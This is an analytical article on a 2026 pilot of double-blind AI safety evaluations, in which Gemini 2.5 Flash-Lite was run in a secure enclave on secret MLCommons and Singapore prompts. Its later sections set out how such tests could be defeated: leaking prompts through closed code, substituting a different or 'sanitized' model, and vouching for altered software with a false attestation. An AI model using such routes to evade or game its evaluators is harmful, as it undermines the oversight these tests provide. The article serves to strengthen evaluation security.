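If the evaluator receives the answers, the prompts are safe, but the answers could reveal the developer's secrets. Suppose the evaluator gets 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so the answers can hold at most about one megabyte in total. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10 gigabytes, about ten thousand times as much. An evaluator that could turn weights into text still could not extract the whole model in one test of this size, but it could extract a description of the architecture, which would take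 up far less space.

More detailed outputs are riskier. Evaluators like to have the probabilities a model gives each possible next token, because these yield more precise results from fewer runs. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these probabilities can also reveal undisclosed facts about a model, such as its hidden dimension (the width of its internal layers). They suggest that this risk might be managed by contract, or by software that detects the systematic querying such an attack needs.

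The evaluator's hidden code needs a stricter allowlist than the developer's because it could leak the developer's weights without using the network, for example by returning a weight matrix as the test's "result". Trask and colleagues require that the evaluator's permitted operations neither reach the network nor leak the developer's intellectual property, but they do not explain how to draw up a list that meets the second condition. That condition is harder to meet because whether an operation leaks a secret depends on what the program does with its output.

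In Trask and colleagues' overview of the method, only summary figures leave the enclave. The design can instead send the evaluator the individual answers, which AVERI's staff needed to see in order to judge them. The evaluator then has to protect those answers, and it can still reveal its questions to the developer by describing its findings in too much detail, which encryption can't prevent.

Some information may leak even if no one decrypts the data. The operator of a machine can usually see how long a job runs and how much encrypted data it produces. A batch of short refusals is smaller than a batch of long, compliant answers, so the size could hint at how the model responded. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues raised a similar concern about larger systems, where the timing of messages between GPUs (the processors that do most of a model's calculation) could reveal details of the model.

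### The seven steps

PySyft turns this chain of guarantees into a procedure that two organisations can follow:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to run a test together.
2. One party starts an enclave, usually at a cloud company, and pays for it. The enclave runs the restricted operating system and PySyft.
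3. Each party connects from its own computer and asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sides' programs must fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its material for the other to download and test against. If they use a standard interface, they can simply name it and skip this step.
5. Each party uploads its real material and code, with any passages it wants to hide blacked out.
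6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, along with confirmation from syft-restrict that the hidden passages use only allowlisted operations. It reviews the code and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they chose when they submitted the code.

The party that starts the enclave, which could be the developer, has one privilege, the ability to switch it off. Doing so would waste the other side's time and could prevent a result, but it would not expose the prompts or the weights, because the memory key disappears when the enclave stops.

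A mock is a fake with the same structure as the real thing. A mock benchmark might contain a few invented questions in the right format, enough to show the developer that its code expects a different kind of file. Without mocks, the two sides would have to find such faults in a sealed machine whose contents neither can fully inspect. EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes a similar use of PySyft in which an outside evaluator studied a developer's private training data. The evaluator wrote and tested its analysis code on mock data, then submitted the code for the developer to review.

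The design needs automatic checks and a restricted enclave as well as approval by both sides, because human reviewers miss things. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a serious weakness in PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier. A user with few privileges could submit code, and once somebody approved it, the server ran it without checking for dangerous operations or properly isolating it. A reviewer who overlooked one malicious line could give the submitter control of the server. The pilot used a later version, 0.10.

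Review also takes up most of the time. In the 2024 trial, preparing and approving a tiny evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making people read the certificates behind it.

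### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency, the idea behind PySyft, as enforcing a chosen rule about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. Its examples include a secret ballot, which gives the public a total without revealing how anyone voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog, which can check a bag for explosives without revealing what else is in it.

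They say most disputes over sensitive information arise because a person who shares it loses control of the copy. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* gives the same reason for attaching release rules to each piece of code in PySyft. The problem is worse when useful facts come bundled with irrelevant ones, as when somebody shows a whole driving licence to prove their age. A trusted inspector can look at everything and report only the relevant fact, but then somebody has to check the inspector. Bucknall and colleagues mention a neutral intermediary as one possible answer for AI evaluations too, but warn that developers may not want to give up control to it. An enclave is an attempt to replace the inspector with a machine that both sides have checked.

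Trask, Bluemke and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, and the double-blind design covers some of them better than others.

| Part | What it requires | How the double-blind design provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody sees the other side's material during processing | Encrypted memory, plus allowlists for hidden code |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the material | Choice of what to release and to whom |
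| Input verification | The material is what its owner says it is | No specific check in the seven steps |
| Output verification | The agreed calculation produced the result | Attestation of the software |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Approval by both parties |

The gap in the third row matters because an enclave can fully protect a set of weights without showing that they are the ones the public uses. The 2020 paper also warns that these tools will enforce bad rules as reliably as good ones, so people still have to decide whose interests the rules should serve.

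### Other schemes for private testing

Enclave-based testing predates the pilot. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source system, built at Microsoft Research India, that supports five arrangements. The two sides can trust the benchmark's owner, the model's owner or a third party, or they can use an enclave or a purely cryptographic method. *TRUCE* compares the last three on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model with 5,153 test items. Each item took 0.0530 seconds on a trusted third party's machine, 0.0535 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with cryptography. The cryptographic version also exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes of data. It avoids having to trust a chip manufacturer, but it is about 230 times slower than an enclave and assumes that everyone knows the model's architecture, which is one of the things Google wanted to hide. An enclave is clearly more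 practical for a large closed model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to close the gap in input verification. An enclave hashes the model, the audit code and the test data, runs the audit, and releases a single combined result. It also publishes an attestation in a public log that ties the result to those hashes. When a member of the public later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log, so the user knows it is the audited model. The seven steps contain nothing equivalent. However, the paper suggests keeping only the weights secret and publishing the code that runs the model, which avoids the problem that allowlists are meant to solve.

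Their prototype was also slow and expensive. It ran a compressed 8-billion-weight Llama model at 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU in the enclaves they used, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues also considered running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips, which would make a false result harder to produce but secrets less safe, because a single broken enclave could leak everything.

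All these schemes mainly test a model by its answers, but some evaluators also want to look inside it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outsiders need access to a model's internals to find risks that its answers do not show. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a standard interface that gives evaluators selected internal signals but never the raw weights, and limits how much information they can take out. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

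Early measurements suggest that running in an enclave slows a model more during such inspection than during plain question-and-answer testing. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an AI model with about 744 billion weights. The enclave slowed the model by 33% to 38% with the inspection tool attached, compared with 5% to 7% in normal use. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, but their explanation for the slowdown is specific enough to check. Encryption mainly slows communication between the main processor and the GPU. A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, which needs little communication, but the inspection tool turns the recording off and makes the processor send every instruction separately. Turning the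 recording off without attaching the tool caused nearly the same slowdown. A better-designed tool could therefore avoid much of the slowdown by turning the recording off only for the layers under inspection.

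## The two test runs and what was reported about them

### The 2024 forerunner

OpenMined first rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using non-confidential material. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

Each organisation set up a small cluster of computers to hold its own material and a mock version of it. The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU that could be part of an enclave. The rest of the procedure was much like the seven steps of the later design. A researcher submitted the evaluation code along with rules for how the real material could be used, and both sides could check a shared log of every action.

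Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues believed this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation between two organisations. It showed that people at a developer and a government institute could agree on a calculation and have an enclave carry it out. The researchers planned to judge the method by how far the participants trusted it, how easy it was to use, and how long each organisation took to gather its internal approvals. The 28 minutes they reported covers only the joint call. They did not publish how long the approvals took, which anyone planning a real test would want to know.

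The trial also involved no real secrets, so neither organisation had to decide whether it trusted the enclave with something valuable. OpenMined acknowledges that it missed the main milestone, which was for two organisations to protect "their actual confidential assets" in this way.

### AVERI's test with the MLCommons prompts

The first test with real secrets took place in the summer of 2026. MINT Research, which read AVERI's account of the pilot, written by Carly Tryens, dates the work to July and August.

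Google supplied a single virtual machine from its A3 range. Intel's TDX encrypted the machine's main memory, and the model ran on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of its own memory. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave when the machine started. PySyft 0.10 handled the two sides' submissions. Google's usual model-serving software produced the answers and communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without a network.

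This description suggests an upper limit on the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the model card does not give. If all the weights were in the GPU's memory at the common two bytes each, the model must have fewer than 40 billion of them. Google presumably didn't mind, but this shows that a published account can reveal information the encryption hid.

The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set. They covered hazards including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

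Trask and colleagues give two version numbers for the benchmark. In their introduction, they describe the prompts as coming from version 1.0, but in their account of the test they refer to the hazards and violation criteria of version 1.4. Both could be right if AVERI used older prompts and graded the answers by newer criteria, but Trask and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. It would matter to anyone trying to repeat the test, because an answer that passes under one set of criteria may fail under another.

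### Singapore's test

Much less is public about the second test. Trask and colleagues describe it in one sentence, which they repeat almost word for word in their conclusion. Their experimental setup section covers only AVERI's test. They do not name the languages or the kinds of harm in the Singapore prompts, or say who judged the answers. They say that AVERI knew about and accepted the code it could not inspect, but do not say whether Singapore did.

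GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, runs a separate public benchmark that gives some idea of what such a test can involve. *Responsible AI Bench* puts 50 adversarial prompts to each model in four local settings. The prompts come from attempts to break models and from web forums in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, and they cover hate speech, insults, sexual content, self-harm, violence and misconduct. On average, the models refuse 87% of them. The pilot used different prompts, and nothing suggests that Gemini's result was similar, but GovTech's page shows how easily an evaluator can publish a rate without publishing the whole test.

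### The results that are missing

Isaac and colleagues direct readers to the technical report for the pilot's "methodology and findings". The report moves from the experimental setup to the discussion without giving any results in between. The table lists the information about each test in the announcement, the technical report and OpenMined's post.

| | AVERI's test | Singapore's test |
|---|---|---|
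| Source of the prompts | AILuminate reserve set | The institute's own set |
| Subjects | Weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime | Harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Judges of the answers | AVERI staff | Not stated |
| Number of prompts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Share of answers that broke the rules | Not stated | Not stated |
| Comparison with Google's ordinary service | None | None |
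| Running time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated |

According to MINT Research, none of the participants published a safety score for Gemini. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a "small-scale" quantitative part, so Google has at least a few numbers that outsiders do not.

An overall score could be published without exposing the prompts, since a single percentage reveals almost nothing about the questions. There may be other good reasons to withhold it. AVERI may have marked too few answers for a meaningful percentage, or Google may have agreed to the trial only if the results stayed private. If so, a sentence in the technical report explaining this would have helped.

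A published score would have been useful because there is little public evidence on this model's safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) reports that, in automated tests with text prompts, the model broke Google's content policies more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The increase was 1.2 percentage points with its "thinking" mode off and 3.7 points with it on. Google's staff checked the flagged answers and concluded that the increases came overwhelmingly from false alarms or minor violations. The card gives only these changes, so a reader cannot tell whether the model breaks the policies in 2% of cases or 20%. An outside evaluator could have measured the overall rate with new prompts.

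Even an announcement that Gemini had passed every item would be hard to interpret without the number of prompts. If AVERI had tried 50 randomly chosen prompts and found no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 6%, using the standard 95% confidence limit (roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts). With 1,000 prompts and no violations, the limit would fall to 0.3%.

Readers would also need to know what AVERI tested. Trask and colleagues don't say whether thinking was on or off, although the model card shows that this affects safety results. They also don't say which release AVERI tested, and Google issued a second version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in September 2025, two months after the one in the model card. The card lists safety filtering among the protections that Google adds to the product rather than to the model itself. If the enclave lacked those filters,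 AVERI tested a less protected system than the one customers use, and a bad answer in the test might never have reached a customer.

AVERI could have checked whether the model in the enclave was Google's normal product by running MLCommons' practice prompts both there and through the ordinary service. Developers already have those prompts, whereas running the secret ones through the ordinary service would have exposed them to Google. If the model behaved much the same in both places, readers could be more confident that it was the normal product. The comparison would catch an honest mistake, such as the wrong version or a missing filter, but it would not rule out a model that behaved differently only on unfamiliar prompts.

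Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Preview (Sep '25) (Non-reasoning)* lists the ordinary service at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test of 1,000 prompts, with 100 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each answer, would cost 21 cents. Even a modest amount of staff time would cost far more, so an account of the hours that Google, AVERI and OpenMined spent would be more useful than the price of the machine.

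*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results, which is a fair standard for judging these omissions. The post is part of a series by an international network of government evaluators, to which Singapore's institute also contributes. If the pilot's participants meant to report only on a method, as they would probably say, they could reasonably leave out the violation rate, but not the running time, staff hours and number of prompts, which describe the method.

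### Lawyers and code review

The participants' main published finding is that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing did. This is believable, but Trask and colleagues don't report the hours spent, the number of meetings or the length of negotiations. They cite the 2024 trial as having found the same thing, and its timings are consistent with this, since people rather than machines took up about 96% of the 28 minutes. But those minutes included no legal negotiation, and the participants were approving a tiny test on public material.

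An earlier OpenMined project needed less legal review than the Gemini pilot. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a trial in which outside researchers studied how the video site Dailymotion recommends videos, without seeing the company's data. Because the data stayed hidden, the trial avoided extensive legal review. The Gemini pilot probably needed more because each side had secrets and had to accept code from the other, whereas only Dailymotion had data to protect. Encryption can ease legal concerns about sharing one dataset, but it doesn't settle who may receive the results or what happens if something goes wrong.

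Engineering was also an obstacle. Google thought rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source parts would be too much work for this project, so some of its code remained closed to inspection. A developer that insisted on finishing such a rebuild first might have been delayed more by the programming than by the contracts.

Only the participants know whether the second test went faster than the first, and they have not published a comparison, which would be especially useful. Much of the work, such as approving PySyft and getting Gemini to run in the enclave, should only have to happen once. If Singapore's test took a tenth of the effort of AVERI's, the method could soon become routine, but it will be used only rarely if every new evaluator needs a new round of negotiation and review.

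The technical report also puts the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and not measured in the pilot. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also took the figure from an outside source in 2024. Independent support for it is mixed. In the measurements that McCann-Sayles and Verma published from the GLM-5.1 trial, plain question-answering slowed by 6.7% on that model and by 11.1% in a second set of measurements, where the time rose from 0.445 to 0.494 seconds. Those tests used different hardware and software from the pilot, so they do not show that its overhead was above 5%. Even an 11% overhead would be trivial for a test of this size, so the claim that computing was not the bottleneck still holds.

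### How close Flash-Lite is to the frontier

Google and OpenMined both describe the tested model as "frontier class", which is a stretch because "frontier" in AI usually means the most capable models of the day.

Google DeepMind's model card describes Flash-Lite as a cheap, fast model for high-volume jobs such as translation and classification. The model was a year old when the pilot took place. The company did not run its Frontier Safety tests, which look for dangerous capabilities, on Flash-Lite. It relied on results from Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, reasoning that Flash-Lite was less capable and so unlikely to reach a danger level that the stronger model had not reached.

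Google also had newer models by August 2026. It had published results for a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March, and by late August a developer had added results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to *Benchmark*, a model comparison posted on Google's forum.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has no score for Flash-Lite, but it does have one for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Sep 2025)* gives that model a score of 142 and ranks it 118th of 248 models, down from 13th when it came out. Flash-Lite is probably weaker still. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives that model, released in May 2026, a score of 155, and another Google model from February scores 156. On VPCT, a test of reasoning about simple physics in pictures, Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)* records 30% for Flash-Lite, against 46% for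 Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91% for the best model.

Flash-Lite is a decent choice for testing whether Google would put real trade secrets into a shared enclave. Its weights are private, and it belongs to the same family as Google's larger 2.5 models, so its code may well contain some of the same secrets. It is less suitable for any findings about weapons or cyberattacks. A weak model may give a harmless answer because it doesn't know how to give a harmful one, and an evaluator can learn little from that about a stronger model that does. The pilot also avoided the engineering problems of running a model too large for one GPU.

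### What the pilot was first to do

The title of Google's announcement refers, without qualification, to "the world's first double-blind AI evaluations". Trask and colleagues make a narrower claim, writing that they believe theirs is the first use of the technology to keep both a frontier-class proprietary model and another organisation's closed benchmark secret.

The title is too broad. The 2024 trial used the same double-blind procedure, although its model and data were public. Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype for private safety tests in 2025. Eleven weeks before Google's announcement, the GLM-5.1 trial put a far larger model than Flash-Lite into an enclave, spread over eight GPUs. Both the prototype and the GLM-5.1 trial used models whose weights anyone could download.

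The narrower claim holds up better. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the existing methods in 2025 and concluded that none dealt adequately with mutual privacy, and that evaluators' secrets were less protected than developers'. None of the earlier enclave trials on language models combined a developer's secret weights with an outsider's secret test. The closest earlier work is probably MedPerf's, on medical imaging models. The pilot differs from it mainly in the kind of model, so the claim needs a qualifier such as "frontier class" to be true. "Proprietary, general-purpose language model" would have made the same distinction with less exaggeration.

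Testing models on hidden questions long predates the pilot. AITE, a programme run by the US standards agency NIST, tests volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment to prevent contamination. Its evaluation period began in the same month as Google's announcement. The pilot's new feature was that it also hid the model from the tester.

Nobody can rule out an earlier private trial, such as one that a government agency ran and never announced. The "we believe" in the technical report is therefore appropriate, and Google's title would have been better with the same qualifier.

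### What can be learned from two completed runs

One successful run is enough to show that the procedure can work. The enclave started, both sides approved the code, the model answered and the evaluator got the answers back. The second successful run showed that a different evaluator could do the same with its own prompts.

Two successful runs are poor evidence that the procedure is reliable. A procedure that worked only a quarter of the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding twice in a row, and Trask and colleagues do not report how many attempts failed before these two succeeded. Both runs also used the same small model, cloud company and software, with experts from Google and OpenMined available to help.

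Completing a run is even weaker evidence that the prompts stayed secret. If somebody at Google had copied them, the model would have given the same answers and AVERI would have noticed nothing. An evaluator could look for a leak afterwards by planting an invented fact in a few prompts and asking later Gemini models about it. If a model reproduced the fact, that would prove something had gone wrong. But a negative result would prove little, because somebody could have copied the prompts without using them for training. Any claim that the prompts stayed secret therefore has to rest on the design of the enclave and on the companies that built and operated it.

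## Who still had to be trusted in the pilot

Isaac and colleagues write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model stay private to their owners. But the design calls for the evaluators to verify this themselves, so that they don't have to take Google's word for it.

Outsiders had to take Google's word on three points in the pilot. They could not inspect some of Gemini's code, they could not rebuild the operating system from its source, and they relied on Google's own service to check the enclave's attestation. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits in one paragraph near the end of the technical report, but neither Google's announcement nor OpenMined's post mentions any of them.

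### Gemini code that outsiders could not inspect

The design lets a developer hide passages of its code if a program can confirm that they use only allowlisted operations. Some operations in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are Google's own and have no open-source version, so AVERI could not rely on either reading or the automatic check for part of the code.

A dishonest programmer at Google could in principle have used that code to send the prompts out. A careless mistake is easier to imagine, because software that serves a commercial model often records requests so that engineers can trace faults, and somebody could have forgotten to turn the recording off.

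The rest of the system offered some protection. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, the enclave's operating system disables cloud logging, so a forgotten log entry would probably have stayed inside the enclave and disappeared with it. Google's model server also communicated through local sockets, so it didn't need a network connection. But the machine had one, because the weights and prompts arrived that way, and Trask and colleagues don't say whether anything prevented the closed code from using it. AVERI risked little by not reading that code if the enclave blocked it from the network, but otherwise had to rely on Google's programmers.

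Attestation also deters programmers from planting a leak. The enclave's measurements included Gemini's software, so any planted leak would have been in a file with a recorded hash. If Google kept a copy of that file, an investigator who later obtained it could prove that it was the one that ran.

Trask and colleagues say they will return to the inference code in future work but give no date. Rebuilding Gemini from open-source parts would let the checker cover everything. A simpler fix might be to confine the closed code to a compartment with no network access and a single channel to PySyft, and let evaluators inspect the compartment instead of the code. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, a review for Google by the security firm NCC Group, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) recommended similar confinement for the program that starts customers' software in Google's enclaves. Confinement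 would keep the prompts from leaking, but it would not show whether the closed code was returning genuine answers.

### An operating system that outsiders cannot rebuild

Reproducible builds are meant to let evaluators work out the expected hash themselves. Google publishes the source code of the Confidential Space operating system and the hashes of its releases, but each build also uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file. An evaluator can therefore use a matching hash to confirm that the enclave is running the release Google published, but not that Google built that release from the public source.

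In their 2024 conference talk *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, Poll and Meyer complained that outside parties often supply the expected hashes with no way for users to audit them. The talk's subtitle calls attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds, which is too strong for this case because a published hash still makes it hard to give one evaluator a special version. To spy on AVERI through the operating system without causing a mismatch, someone would have had to put the spying code into a release that other Confidential Space customers also use. Google's intended customers include banks that pool data to detect fraud, and their security staff might have found the code.

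An honest company can also ship a bad release if an intruder or a faulty tool alters the build. Trask and colleagues say that an outside party has validated Google's build process, but they don't name that party. Pey and colleagues tested the running system in the spring of 2025 and found no major vulnerabilities. The most notable problems they found were of low severity, such as an operating-system kernel that lacked several standard protections. This is good evidence about the product in general, but the review came more than a year before the pilot and its listed scope does not include GPUs. Google Cloud's account of the threats it has considered leaves out tampering with the firmware and operating-system supply chain.

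A simpler mistake would be to start the wrong version of Confidential Space. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes a production version, which locks out the person running the machine, and a debugging version, which gives that person full control. With the debugging version, that person could have read the prompts. An attestation shows which version is running, but users have to check it. Pey and colleagues warned that customers might not realise how much depends on this check, and found no other control that would catch the error. Trask and colleagues don't say which version the pilot used, though a test with real secrets would presumably have used the production one.

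They also leave the rebuilding problem to future work, but there are techniques for solving it. Google could make everything except the signatures reproducible and attach the signatures afterwards, so that outsiders could compare the rest. Poll and Meyer showed how to build a complete operating system reproducibly, and two existing enclave projects use their method. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes running the build itself inside an enclave, which certifies that a given file came from a given version of the source. Nobody has to repeat the build, so this might suit a process that needs secret keys. Users would then rely on enclave hardware both to build the software and to run it.

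### Google's check on its own enclave

The design lets each side check the chip maker's signature itself, without a central verification service, but in the pilot Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this "increases the trust placed in" Google.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, its attestation service collects evidence from the enclave and compares it with reference values and policies that Google maintains. If everything matches, the service issues a signed token that the enclave can show to others. Engineers call this the passport model, because a border officer who accepts a passport relies on the government that issued it. Similarly, an evaluator who accepts the token relies on Google to vouch for the enclave.

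This is the most important of the three departures from the design, because a false token could conceal either of the other two. In the earlier example of the altered settings file, a dishonest verification service could have reported the expected hash, and the evaluator would have sent its prompts. An honest service could also make a mistake. For example, Google Cloud says the service and the enclave could interpret the same start-up record differently, allowing an unsafe setting to pass.

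Intel's part of the system, not Google's software, makes the underlying measurement on these machines, so anyone cheating would have had to interfere with the verification service or its reference values. Pey and colleagues considered an insider who tampers with those values. They list signature checks and an audit trail as existing safeguards, and suggest requiring several people to approve each change. These measures could stop a rogue employee, but they offer much less protection against a decision by Google itself, which controls the signing keys and its own records.

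An outside verifier would be a better safeguard, and Google already offers one. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* lists Intel Trust Authority, a service run by the chip maker, as an alternative to Google's own verifier. *Innovate with Confidential Computing* (Kolga and Lo, 2025) presented it as a free option for customers who want a verifier independent of the cloud company. Rene Kolga, a Google product manager, later co-wrote the pilot's technical report, so the team presumably knew about this option.

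Intel's service may not have been available for the pilot. Kolga and Lo wrote in July 2025 that Google supported it only on C3 machines, and the pilot ran on an A3 machine with a GPU. By June 2026, Intel (2026) described a joint check for machines with GPUs, in which Intel verifies the processor and NVIDIA verifies the H100 GPU. Intel says the check works on "certain" cloud services but doesn't name them. Trask and colleagues promise to revisit the verification problem but don't say whether they tried Intel's service or plan to.

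Pey and colleagues conclude that using Intel's service removes the need for implicit trust in Google. They add that someone who compromised the Intel service would still need a rogue counterpart at Google, so neither company could easily cheat alone. Their conclusion goes slightly too far, because Intel would still compare the enclave with reference values signed by Google. If Google signed a corrupted release, Intel would approve it. An evaluator therefore needs both an outside verifier and an operating system that outsiders can check against its source code.

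An evaluator could also check the hardware's reports without a verification service. Google Cloud says open-source tools can fetch these reports directly from its Confidential VMs, the general-purpose encrypted machines on which Confidential Space is built. With similar access in a double-blind test, AVERI could have checked Intel's signature itself, as the design intends.

### When the cloud company owns the model

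An ordinary customer can easily accept that the cloud operator and chip maker will not collude, since a cloud company usually has little use for a hospital's scans or a bank's records. The evaluators in the pilot, however, were hiding their prompts from the company that ran the machine.

Google Cloud recommends that, for the highest security, the data owners, the software's author and the machine's operator should be separate parties who distrust one another. In the pilot, Google owned the weights, wrote the software that served the model and supplied the machine. It had also made the operating system and the verification service, which Google's scheme treats as neutral. Google Cloud's security overview considers a malicious operator, meaning the customer who rents the machine, but excludes attacks on Google Cloud itself.

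Common ownership does not by itself defeat the design. If the evaluators had been able to rebuild the software and check Intel's signature, Google would still have needed a chip maker's help, or a flaw in the hardware or software, to read the prompts. Intel and NVIDIA have no obvious reason to help Google cheat on a safety test. But because of the pilot's shortcuts, Google could have run altered software and issued a false token for it without such help. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google not to cheat deliberately, much as they would under a zero-logging agreement, although cheating would have taken far more work and probably left more traces.

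Security research published since 2025 has also shown that attackers with physical access to a machine can defeat some of the protections in current enclave hardware. The manufacturers have fixed some of the flaws, but they do not promise that their products will prevent other physical attacks. A company that owns the data centre has physical access to its machines, so even the full design would protect evaluators better against a curious engineer working remotely than against the company as a whole.

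Memory encryption is a good reply to these worries because it is meant to keep out the operator as well as everyone else. Google Cloud says the encryption protects against both direct inspection of memory and its accidental capture in a crash log. When it announced the Intel-based version of Confidential Space, Google Cloud also promised "hardened protection against cloud service provider access".

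Google also had more to lose than to gain by cheating deliberately. It sells Confidential Space to companies on the promise that the operator cannot see their data, and a proven case of spying would seriously damage that business. Cheating would have gained it only some safety prompts for a small, year-old model, in a test with no published score. The temptation would be greater if a government contract or permission to release a model depended on the result.

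The pilot made accidental leaks much less likely, and these are what most people who worry about contamination have in mind. Tlaie and Farrell sort the threats to remote evaluations by how much skill and intent they require. Some require little of either, such as a misconfigured testing environment that exposes evaluation data to other teams. A prompt sent through an ordinary API can also end up in logs, monitoring tools and abuse filters run by people who may never have heard of the evaluator. In the pilot, the prompts should have been readable only inside one sealed machine, so a leak would have required a specific fault in that machine's software or a deliberate effort.

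The pilot's setup protects an evaluator far better against accidents than a zero-logging agreement does, even though the code is closed and the attestation service is Google's own. It also protects better against a single dishonest employee, who would have to get past encryption and internal controls. It adds much less protection against cheating authorised by Google's leadership.

### Which Gemini was in the enclave

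An evaluator also needs to know that it has tested the model the public uses. Trask and colleagues do not address this, and the model's name isn't enough to confirm it, because several versions share that name. There were releases in July and September 2025, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* also records a June preview.

The attestation, even if accurate, probably didn't show the evaluator which weights the software had loaded either. Google Cloud says the measurements cover the start-up software, the operating system's kernel and the package containing the customer's program. Google streamed Gemini's weights into the enclave separately, as the system was starting, so they may not have been part of any measured file.

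Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking a hash or digital signature of the model before a test begins, so that nobody can substitute a simpler or "sanitized" one. PySyft could have hashed the weights as they arrived without showing them to anyone. But the evaluator would then have needed a hash of the public model to compare it with, and some reason to believe that Google's ordinary servers were running that model. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by putting the public service in an enclave too, which would be a much larger project than a pilot.

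Matching hashes may also be too strict a test. Trask and colleagues say that the weights in the enclave were uncompressed. Companies often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, and if Google does this for its public service, the two hashes would differ even though both copies came from the same training. The evaluator would then need to get an explanation from Google or test whether the difference affected the answers.

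As a simple first step, Google could have signed a statement naming the exact release and listing any differences from the public service. Outsiders would still have had to trust Google, but the company would have committed itself to a specific claim that a whistleblower or regulator could later prove false. The statement would also have helped prevent an accidental mix-up between releases. Google had little reason to swap in a safer model to impress the public in the pilot, because it announced no score, but doing so would be tempting in a test whose result customers or regulators were waiting for.

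### What each party could have done

The table includes the evaluators and their suppliers because Google had to trust them with access to an enclave containing its weights. They also had to be trusted with the prompts, since a leak from outside the enclave would have spoiled the test just as a leak from inside would have.

| Party | What it must be trusted not to do | Whether the pilot checked it |
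|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Send prompts out through Gemini's closed code | Partly: the enclave measured the software, but AVERI could not inspect all of it |
| Google DeepMind | Supply a different model from the public one | No check reported |
| Google Cloud | Put hidden code in the operating system | Partly: the source and hashes are public, but outsiders could not reproduce the builds |
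| Google Cloud | Vouch for an enclave running the wrong software | Not independently: Google's own service verified the attestation |
| Intel and NVIDIA | Certify false chips, leak the chips' secrets or help Google read the memory | No: the method assumes they will not |
| OpenMined | Leave a way for data to escape through PySyft | Partly: the source is public, but Trask and colleagues report no outside audit for the pilot |
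| AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute | Use the test's output to extract Gemini's weights or design | Partly: the procedure requires Google to approve the evaluator's code, but no one reports an attempt to extract secrets |
| AVERI, MLCommons, its prompt suppliers and the Singapore institute | Reveal the prompts before or after the test | No: the enclave cannot check this, though MLCommons' suppliers worked under non-disclosure terms |

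## How news outlets and researchers described the pilot

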